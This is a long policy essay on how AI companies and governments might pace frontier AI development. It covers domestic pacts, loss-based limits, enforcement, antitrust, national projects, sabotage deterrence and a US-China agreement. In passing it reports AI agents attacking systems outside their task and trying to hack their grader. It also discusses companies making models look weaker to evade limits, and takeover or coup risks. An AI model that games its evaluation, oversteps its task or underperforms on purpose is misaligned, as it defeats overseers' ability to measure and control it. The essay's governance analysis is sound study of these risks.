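In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. A small advantage in models doesn't automatically bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions whether the contest will be decided in a short window, noting that Amodei's date for transformative AI has moved from 2026–2027 to 2028. Lawfare adds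 that an arms race has no finish line, because weapons developed in one country have usually spread quickly to others able to build them.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines whether AI will follow that pattern by modelling two competing economies. Better AI is used more widely, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Copying and the slow pace of investment limit the lead this feedback can produce. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, early leads fade as technology spreads, while in others the feedback is strong enough to turn even a modest lead into lasting dominance.

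Slowing down is a reasonable gamble if leads fade, because a country can recover from being overtaken for six months. But if leads become entrenched, the country might never catch up. Sytsma finds that the trailing side gains far more by acting while the gap is small, so a leader that slows down should decide in advance what would make it speed up again.

A developer could gain lasting dominance through an intelligence explosion, which is hard to reverse once it has begun, or through deployment and reinvestment alone. Parrack's version of pacing limits research but not deployment, so the leader would keep its advantage in deployment and reinvestment. This pacing would not protect the leader against a rival that starts an intelligence explosion first.

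Whether a leader should slow down also depends on the size of the safety risk. Suppose a sprint carries a 40% risk of catastrophe for either side, a slower programme would cut the leader's risk to 20%, and a rival's safe success is worth half as much to the leader as its own. Slowing down is then better if the chance of being overtaken is below 40%. If the rival's success is worth nothing to the leader, the threshold falls to 25%. If a sprint carries only a 10% risk and slowing down halves it, the threshold is 10% even when the rival's success is worth half.

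Sytsma's model assumes that everyone's AI works reliably, with no alignment failures. But a rival that overtakes the leader by neglecting safety may be unable to control its AI. Its lead would then be worth little to it, and any resulting catastrophe could also harm the country that slowed down.

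## Pacing agreed among companies in one country

A country's leading company can't slow down by the country's whole lead over foreign rivals and stay in front, because its nearest competitor is usually in the same country. In an invented example, company A leads, companies B, C and D are one, two and four months behind it, and the nearest foreign rival is six months behind. The example assumes that no company copies another and that every company outside the pacing agreement works at full speed.

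| Who slows down | Nearest company at full speed | Most time gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 month |
| A, C and D | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D | 4 months |
| All four | Foreign rival | 6 months |

If company A slows down alone, another company builds the dangerous model only a month later than A would have, however long A spends on its own safety work. If C and D join A but B does not, they add no further delay, which gives B a lot of bargaining power.

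Amodei thinks one company's restraint can still change what the others do. In his November essay he describes instructing new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but a recent example supports it. When Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators in September, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). However, copying a three-month delay would be a bigger sacrifice for a competitor than bringing in evaluators.

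### What the companies' own policies allow

Companies' safety policies have accounted for this problem. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training if its safeguards fell short. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

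Each exception makes sense for a single company, because holding back a dangerous model prevents little extra harm if a competitor has already released a similar one. But if every company has such an exception, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

OpenAI has since made stronger promises. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September that the company would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, as its framework requires. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. His view is hard to reconcile with the 2025 exception. A pact would be easier to trust if its members deleted such exceptions.

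### From the July letter to Amodei's three steps

The idea of a pact moved from staff to chief executives in about six weeks. On 29 July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the letter that became *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories, who included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked only for American support in developing the tools to pace AI internationally. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

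The Hugging Face incident made the danger less hypothetical. OpenAI's agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task, and Amodei writes that some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that it would be a mistake to see it as one company's failure. His view has some support, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models by the start of August, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In Anthropic's cases, the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to its September review *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

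Pressure grew in the second week of September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose a restraint that the executives felt unable to adopt alone.

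On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second is the domestic pact.

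Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay the day it appeared. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it came out, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz points out that it was not yet clear whether the four companies meant the same thing by "slow".

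### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has done more of what Amodei proposed than any other company. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has begun working with embedded evaluators and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expected to delay the automation of AI research by about two months. If the delay is proportional to the wait, Anthropic's policy delays its own automation by 9 to 14 days, which makes it a useful trial of the mechanism but a tiny slowdown.

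OpenAI had a larger, though unplanned, interruption when it paused training in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has also published data on its models' progress and proposed shared limits.

Musk's and Hassabis's statements on 12 September did not commit SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind to anything specific. The industry's chief executives later signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. By early December, the companies had agreed on much more about inspection than about the pace of development.

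### What a pact could limit

Release dates are the easiest to limit because everybody can see a release. But a company that holds a model back from customers can still use it for research, and by December Anthropic had three unreleased models that it could have used this way. A pact on release dates alone could therefore leave the most dangerous work unrestricted. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by requiring a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.

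A limit on research compute would cover that internal work. Companies already record how they use their chips, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures that the company now reports: how it allocates compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. The limit would become less effective over time because algorithms keep improving, so a fixed amount of compute produces better models every year.

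Limits on capability don't have that weakness. In September Amodei was open to either a cap on research compute or a rule blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. By November, Parekh reports, he preferred the threshold because it rewards companies for making their models safer. It also suits a pact because a company that finishes its safety work early can move on without renegotiating. But capability is hard to measure. Kinniment and colleagues find that the research skills that matter most are getting harder to measure, and a company that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to make its model look weak.

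### The proposal to limit how well models predict text

Pachocki proposes to solve the measurement problem with a quantity that developers already track in pretraining, which is how well a model predicts the next token. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Both numbers fall as prediction improves. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

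On 22 November Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the newest models scored below 0.8. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls these perplexity scores, but perplexity as defined above can't be lower than 1, so they must be some form of loss. Pachocki wanted developers to promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. He also wanted them to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

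On 30 November, Altman and Brockman developed this into a general policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

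Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The first is that loss ignores the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's composite capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
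| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index differ by 22 points. At the pace Anthropic's models were improving before October 2025, a gain of that size took about a year and a half, so a limit on loss alone could miss a great deal of progress.

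His second objection is that a company can change the number by changing how it organises training or formats the evaluation. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. A shared test would make the values comparable, but companies could still manipulate their results. They would want to look worse, which is easier than the usual cheating to look better. For example, a developer could let its model get slightly worse at predicting text that no customer cares about.

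Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score, which the model can sometimes raise by cheating. The Hugging Face agents, for example, tried to hack their own grader.

These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki always wanted other measurements as well. Loss can help forecast a model's strength before reinforcement learning begins, when a company would still lose fairly little by stopping. Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure is imprecise, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed, but using several would still help because a company would have to game all of them at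 once.

### Who checks, and what happens to a cheat

Competitors are unlikely to show each other their unreleased models, so a pact needs someone they all trust with the evidence. Embedded evaluators are mainly useful for filling this role. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic plans to draw them from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

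METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests how a pact could be checked without exposing research secrets. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. The same arrangement could work for a pact, since competitors need to know only whether a company is over the limit. They would have to trust the evaluator a lot, though, because even the researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

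For the pact to hold, a company that breaks it must also lose more than it gains. Suppose the four companies in the first example all run at half speed, and B secretly goes back to full speed for four months before an evaluator notices. B gains two months of progress on the others, so it goes from one month behind A to one month ahead. If the others respond by speeding up again, the pact is over and B keeps its lead. B might lose some staff and customers if the breach became public, but only somebody who can stop B from using the resulting model can take the gain away.

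Amodei therefore wants government agencies, or testers they license, to have the power to block both releases and internal training runs. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train and contrasts it with OpenAI's proposal, which has no role for government and no means of enforcement. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied. Because a licensing agency could make mistakes or abuse its power, he asks for a defined administrative process to limit that risk. Without some outside enforcement, a pact depends on each company believing that the others will accept being overtaken.

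### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A signed pact would make the plaintiffs' case much easier, because it would be stronger evidence than public statements, which people can make because they share an opinion, without having agreed to act on it.

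Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. A pact about AI differs in many ways, but companies that defended one by saying competition is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

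How much of an obstacle antitrust law is depends on what the companies want to agree on. Altman is probably right that OpenAI can do safety work and adopt outside evaluation without an exemption. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, and he is probably right that the agreements that would slow progress the most need government support. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

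Companies can reduce their antitrust risk in two ways. Each can adopt limits on its own, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. American law generally allows parallel conduct without an agreement, but if companies publicly invite each other to match their limits, a plaintiff could use that as evidence of one. It is safer for a law or a regulator to set the limit, because a company that obeys a legal requirement hasn't made an agreement with its competitors.

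### Sacks's challenge and the charge of capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. Refusing, he wrote, would show that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. The challenge is fair for anything a company can do alone, and Anthropic's 14-day wait partially answers it. But a joint slowdown agreed without the government would have strengthened the lawsuit that subscribers brought six days later. If one company had slowed down alone, the time gained would have been limited to its lead over the other.

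The charge of regulatory capture is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to the handful of well-resourced companies building the most capable systems, and should exempt start-ups. This partly answers the charge, but those few companies also compete with each other, and some limits would favour the leader among them. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead in capability and every company gains 1 point a month. If a pact halves every company's speed, the follower stays 10 points behind for as long as the pact lasts. If the pact stops every company at the leader's current level, the follower catches up in ten months.

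Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead when he expressed his preference for capability thresholds, so that preference is some evidence against the charge. It is far from conclusive, because a threshold that companies may pass once their safeguards are good enough favours the company with the best safety team, and Anthropic presumably thinks it has the best one.

### Investors and newcomers

A company that slows down alone can lose investors to one that hasn't. ABC News describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards potentially record-breaking share sales. Altman has postponed OpenAI's beyond 2026, saying that the company has too much safety work to do and can do it better as a private company. A pact should worry investors less, because no member loses customers to another and all of them can keep selling their existing models. Berkowitz describes the choice as between historic riches and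 slightly less historic ones. That seems right for a delay of months, but a company that has borrowed heavily against several years of rapid growth may not survive a longer one.

Newcomers matter more the longer a pact lasts. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the cost of using models, a company with a hundredth of the members' compute could reach a fixed limit in about 22 months. By then, start-ups that are exempt today could be at the frontier. A rule limited to named or large companies would miss them until somebody updated it. A capability threshold written into law would apply to any company in the country that reached it. Domestic law wouldn't cover foreign developers, though, so the pact can gain no more time than the country's lead allows.

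### What the American government can already do

The US government has already delayed frontier models without a new law. Lawfare describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

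These events show that the government can act quickly when it wants to. They also changed the politics of a pact. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all published detailed proposals for regulation within five weeks. A company that expects the government to intervene anyway has more reason to prefer predictable rules. Amodei says he wants to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

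The existing powers are, however, a weak way to pace development. The June measures delayed customers' access by weeks, which isn't the same as delaying research. The government also has no published standard for when it will intervene, so competitors can't rely on it to treat them equally. If it held back one company's model for 19 days and left the others alone, it would mostly change which company was ahead.

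New legislation could fix both problems, but it may not come in time. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, but it would still need President Trump's signature. States can act sooner, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave them free to go further. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, Congress may not have passed a binding limit by the time the companies most need one.

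## A single national or allied project

A government that doesn't trust companies to keep a pact, or its legislature to act in time, could take over frontier development itself. If a single project absorbs every frontier company in the country, no domestic competitor is left to cheat, and the project could in principle use the country's whole lead over other countries to work on safety.

The idea's official supporters in the United States mostly want to go faster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

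### Three designs

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that the government could start a national project by nationalising the AI companies, forming a public-private partnership with them or setting up its own programme. Officials would have the final say over what to train and when, though in a partnership the companies would keep some influence. How the owners were treated would depend on politics. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the companies and pay their owners next to nothing.

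A government project that started from scratch would have trouble catching up with the companies. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. In 2026, America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion, or 2% of GDP, on computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. A new project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would have a quarter of that budget, so it would have to take over the companies' chips.

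A second design is a laboratory that several states own together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed one in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its member states would forbid anyone outside the consortium, including their own companies, to develop advanced AI. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is one model for sharing control, since each member state has one vote on its council. But the United States hosts about three quarters of the world's advanced AI compute and is unlikely to accept one vote among twenty.

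An alliance could also pool compute without merging AI developers into a single project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to combine their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains, and to do joint research on safety and security, while private companies continue to build the models. Amodei and Hassabis made a related proposal, for an American-led alliance on AI rules, at a closed-door G7 lunch in June 2026. Canada supported it, but no binding agreement followed (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

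| Design | Who controls development | What happens to private developers |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | They become state property or contractors, or stop frontier work |
| Jointly owned laboratory | The member states, under agreed voting rules | Their governments forbid them to build frontier models |
| Compute alliance | Companies, under rules their governments coordinate | They keep building and competing |

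Only the first two designs end the race between companies. The third might give democracies a longer lead, but they would still need a domestic pact or law to use that lead for safety.

### What one project could gain

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for building a lead and then using it to improve safety. He wrote that every month of lead matters for safety. He thought that with a lead of only two months, the United States would race through an intelligence explosion with no margin. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or moving much of its compute to alignment research. He considered a treaty with China fanciful, so he saw an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead as the main hope, and perhaps the only one.

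The lead in 2026 is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. If it is six months, as Sullivan estimates, one delay of that length would erase it. Sullivan also cautioned that the push to stay ahead shouldn't come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson, but he and Aschenbrenner both let the leader decide how much of the lead to give up.

Pooling compute could lengthen the lead. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, and a project with all of America's would have about three times as much as Google. If it put the same share of its compute into research as Google does, its research would be about 1.7 times as fast, according to the square-root rule from Parrack's estimate. Alternatively, it could match Google's pace with a third of the pooled compute and use the rest for safety work and existing customers. These are upper limits, because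 much of America's AI compute does work unrelated to building frontier models.

Allies would add little compute at first, since the European Union has less than 5% of the world total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany. A German site approved at the end of 2026 would therefore open in mid-2030, too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. The United Arab Emirates, which isn't a democracy, was the fastest of the ten countries they studied, at 22 months. Allies could help sooner by restricting the chipmaking equipment they sell to China, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan.

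Better security may be a bigger advantage than extra compute. A single project has fewer sites to guard than several companies do, and a government can vet staff and call on its intelligence agencies. Tighter security would protect the project's lead and slow any rival that depends on copying. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project but list limited proliferation and central control of safeguards among its advantages. They add that a government could slow or halt one project more easily than many.

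Merging the companies would also delay progress. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that government overreach towards the frontier companies would slow innovation and erode foreign trust in American technology. Suppose the merger delays the project by four months, cutting a six-month lead to two. If the project then moves 1.7 times as fast as its rival, it needs almost six months to regain the lost four months. A government that waits to merge the companies until the dangerous models are a few months away would lose most of its lead just when it wanted to use it.

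### Speed, power and secrecy

Barnett and Scher compare a national project with three other paths. "Light touch" is roughly the present system of private development with little government intervention. In "threat of sabotage", countries deter one another from building dangerous AI. They prefer "off switch and halt", which involves building the capacity to stop frontier AI worldwide and then using it.

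| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values or regimes locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project is better than the present system only at preventing misuse. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers who think misaligned superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, and they apply to a project that races for unilateral control over AI. A project that spent its lead on alignment should be less likely to lose control of its AI.

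But the project might not stay slow. Its leaders would have to justify its budget, and the easiest way to do so is to say that China is about to win. Officials who believe that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the world have a strong reason to treat every month spent on safety as a month lost. Barnett and Scher suggest that civilian advisers, public input, cautious leaders, and even bureaucracy might restrain such officials. The two also want a plan, made in advance, for recognising that the project has become too dangerous and turning it towards a halt. Carrying out that plan may require people to give up power they have only just acquired.

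The concentration of power would be dangerous even if the AI worked as intended. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. They want such an AI to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But they doubt that a hurried, secret project could work out how to build an AI that does this, or that any democratic institution could effectively limit so much power.

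Private development can concentrate power too. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. In some other nuclear-armed countries, more than one person makes that decision, and a national project could adopt a similar rule for training or deploying its most powerful models. Barnett and Scher think it unclear whether leaving AI to several companies would spread power more evenly, because AI could still produce extreme inequality and one company could still attempt a takeover. However, a single project removes the competitors who might notice and resist a takeover.

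It would also lose much of the outside scrutiny that companies now face. Outsiders know what they do about Anthropic's acceleration because METR could examine the company and publish its main conclusions. A classified project could admit evaluators with security clearances but forbid them to tell the public what they found. The government would be both developer and regulator. Under Amodei's proposal, which Ryan (2026) discusses in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, the state could block dangerous models without having a product of its own to defend. That seems better if the companies can be made to obey.

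### The choice between spies and bombs

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a national project that a rival sees as an attempt at domination. The rival can keep pace if it is able to steal the project's work, but if good security prevents theft, it may attack before the project succeeds. Concentrating the work at a few secure sites also makes it easier to destroy.

In their view, a country can avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways, none of them promising. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it needs so much energy, equipment and staff. Or the rivals might think they can win, which would happen only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety.

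The argument depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman adopt this assumption from advocates of racing, without claiming it is true, to show how dangerous racing would be if it were. If AI's military benefits arrived gradually and spread quickly, a rival would have less reason to attack, but a government would also have less reason to create the project.

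Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over seemingly harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, which is when a cautious project would most want to slow down.

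### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists hope this danger can create stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described the idea in 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to a dangerous capability, so that no country finds it worthwhile to pursue one. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks or corrupted training data and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. States have sabotaged rivals' projects before, as when the Allies attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the United States and Israel used a cyberattack against Iran's.

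Barnett and Scher write that this deterrence would require both sides to know which activities would provoke sabotage, and to believe that the other is able and willing to carry it out. Each must also be able to detect a forbidden project and stop it before it succeeds. If detection takes *D* months, the response takes *A* months and the project could finish *B* months after breaking the rule, then *D* + *A* must be less than *B*.

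A slow project would benefit from the threat of sabotage because a less cautious rival couldn't simply sprint past it. The threat would push back the rival's date in the time budget without any agreement, and the slow project would have little reason to fear sabotage in return. But the rival has to be able to tell that the project is slow, and what the project could do next matters as much as its current speed.

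Suppose the project uses a quarter of its compute for research and is eight months from a dangerous capability. Under the square-root rule, it could get there in four months if it switched all its compute to research. A rival that needs five months to detect and stop a sprint has enough time while the project stays slow, but would be too late if the project sped up. The rival may therefore attack a project that has done nothing wrong. The pooled compute that made the project attractive also creates a compute overhang, meaning computing power that a developer holds back but could suddenly use. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could give rivals more time to respond by dismantling data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. That would make the project safer from attack, but it would also remove much of the project's advantage.

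Security creates a similar conflict. Deterrence works only if projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them, whereas a leader that wants to stay ahead must keep rival states out too. Detection is also getting harder. A large pretraining run is fairly easy to find and disrupt, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on existing models, which may need far fewer chips. Victims also learn from each attack how to defend themselves, so deterrence may weaken over time. It could give a slow project some extra time, but probably not the decade that the AI Futures Project wants.

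### Two races against opponents who weren't racing

A national project is much easier to justify if a rival is racing. Twice in the twentieth century, American experts were convinced that one was, and they were wrong. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, recounts both mistakes through the physicist Leo Szilárd and the strategist Daniel Ellsberg.

In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging work on the bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

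The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the American project when he learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. The project continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

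The second mistake began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. A report to President Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap", and American intelligence expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four, compared with about forty American ones. The government classified this finding above top secret, and the American build-up continued.

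Belfield chose these cases as warnings and accepts that they aren't a representative sample, so they don't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. The United States also made the opposite mistake, expecting the first Soviet bomb to take a decade when it took four years. Szilárd wasn't foolish either, since German scientists had discovered fission and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one could justify the project. The stronger lesson is that correcting the mistake didn't stop either build-up, because secrecy kept the news from many of the people involved and both programmes had acquired a momentum of their own.

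AI differs from both cases because the rival's ability is partly public. Anyone can test China's released models, and they are only months behind. It is still uncertain whether China is sprinting towards superintelligence or mainly trying to build useful products. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is sprinting yet. Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* discusses how much the two countries' strategies differ.

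Whether a national project makes sense could depend on how likely a rival is to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, they will go ahead. But if better intelligence about China's programme lowered the 20% estimate to 5%, they would do better to hold back. Gathering that intelligence might therefore improve safety more than building another data centre.

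A rival can make the same mistake about a country that has chosen restraint. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed the Americans were cheating. A deliberately slow but secret American AI project could provoke China in the same way unless China could check its pace.

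## An agreement between the United States and China to go slowly

The United States and China would each have less reason to fear a slow project in the other country if they could check its pace. If they slowed down together, each could also wait much longer than its lead alone would allow, because its main rival would be waiting too.

The most detailed design for such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which six writers led by Thomas Larsen published for the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes it as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario assumes that America makes good decisions, while other countries behave as the group thinks they would in reality. According to Astral Codex Ten, they try to thwart America when they have a reason to. The scenario can therefore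 help to show whether a deal would work if the US government wanted one, but not how likely the government is to want it.

### The terms, year by year

In 2029 an American president proposes the deal and China accepts. Large owners of data centres, and the chipmakers that supply them, publicly declare what they have bought and sold. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the first declarations cover companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Within a year they cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute.

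Meanwhile, developers halt all new training runs. They can keep selling their existing models, and each country fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year most of the world has joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

Training restarts in 2030, but developers must publish almost all their research, including how they train each model. Competitors and outside auditors can then warn about a dangerous method, and regulators can ban it. Customers' conversations stay private, and developers don't release the weights of frontier models. Each country regulates its own companies while the other countries check, as Kokotajlo explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, so there is no world regulator. Because the methods are public and progress is slower, dozens of companies catch up with the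 frontier.

Until 2035, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. They try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs instead of better methods, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a method that has leaked. Each country also builds its new data centres where the other could quickly seize or destroy them if the deal collapsed, so America's are in Mongolia and China's are in Canada.

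In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and developers hold it there for about five years while they use it to work on alignment. By 2040 the regulators trust the results enough to let developers begin moving carefully towards superintelligence.

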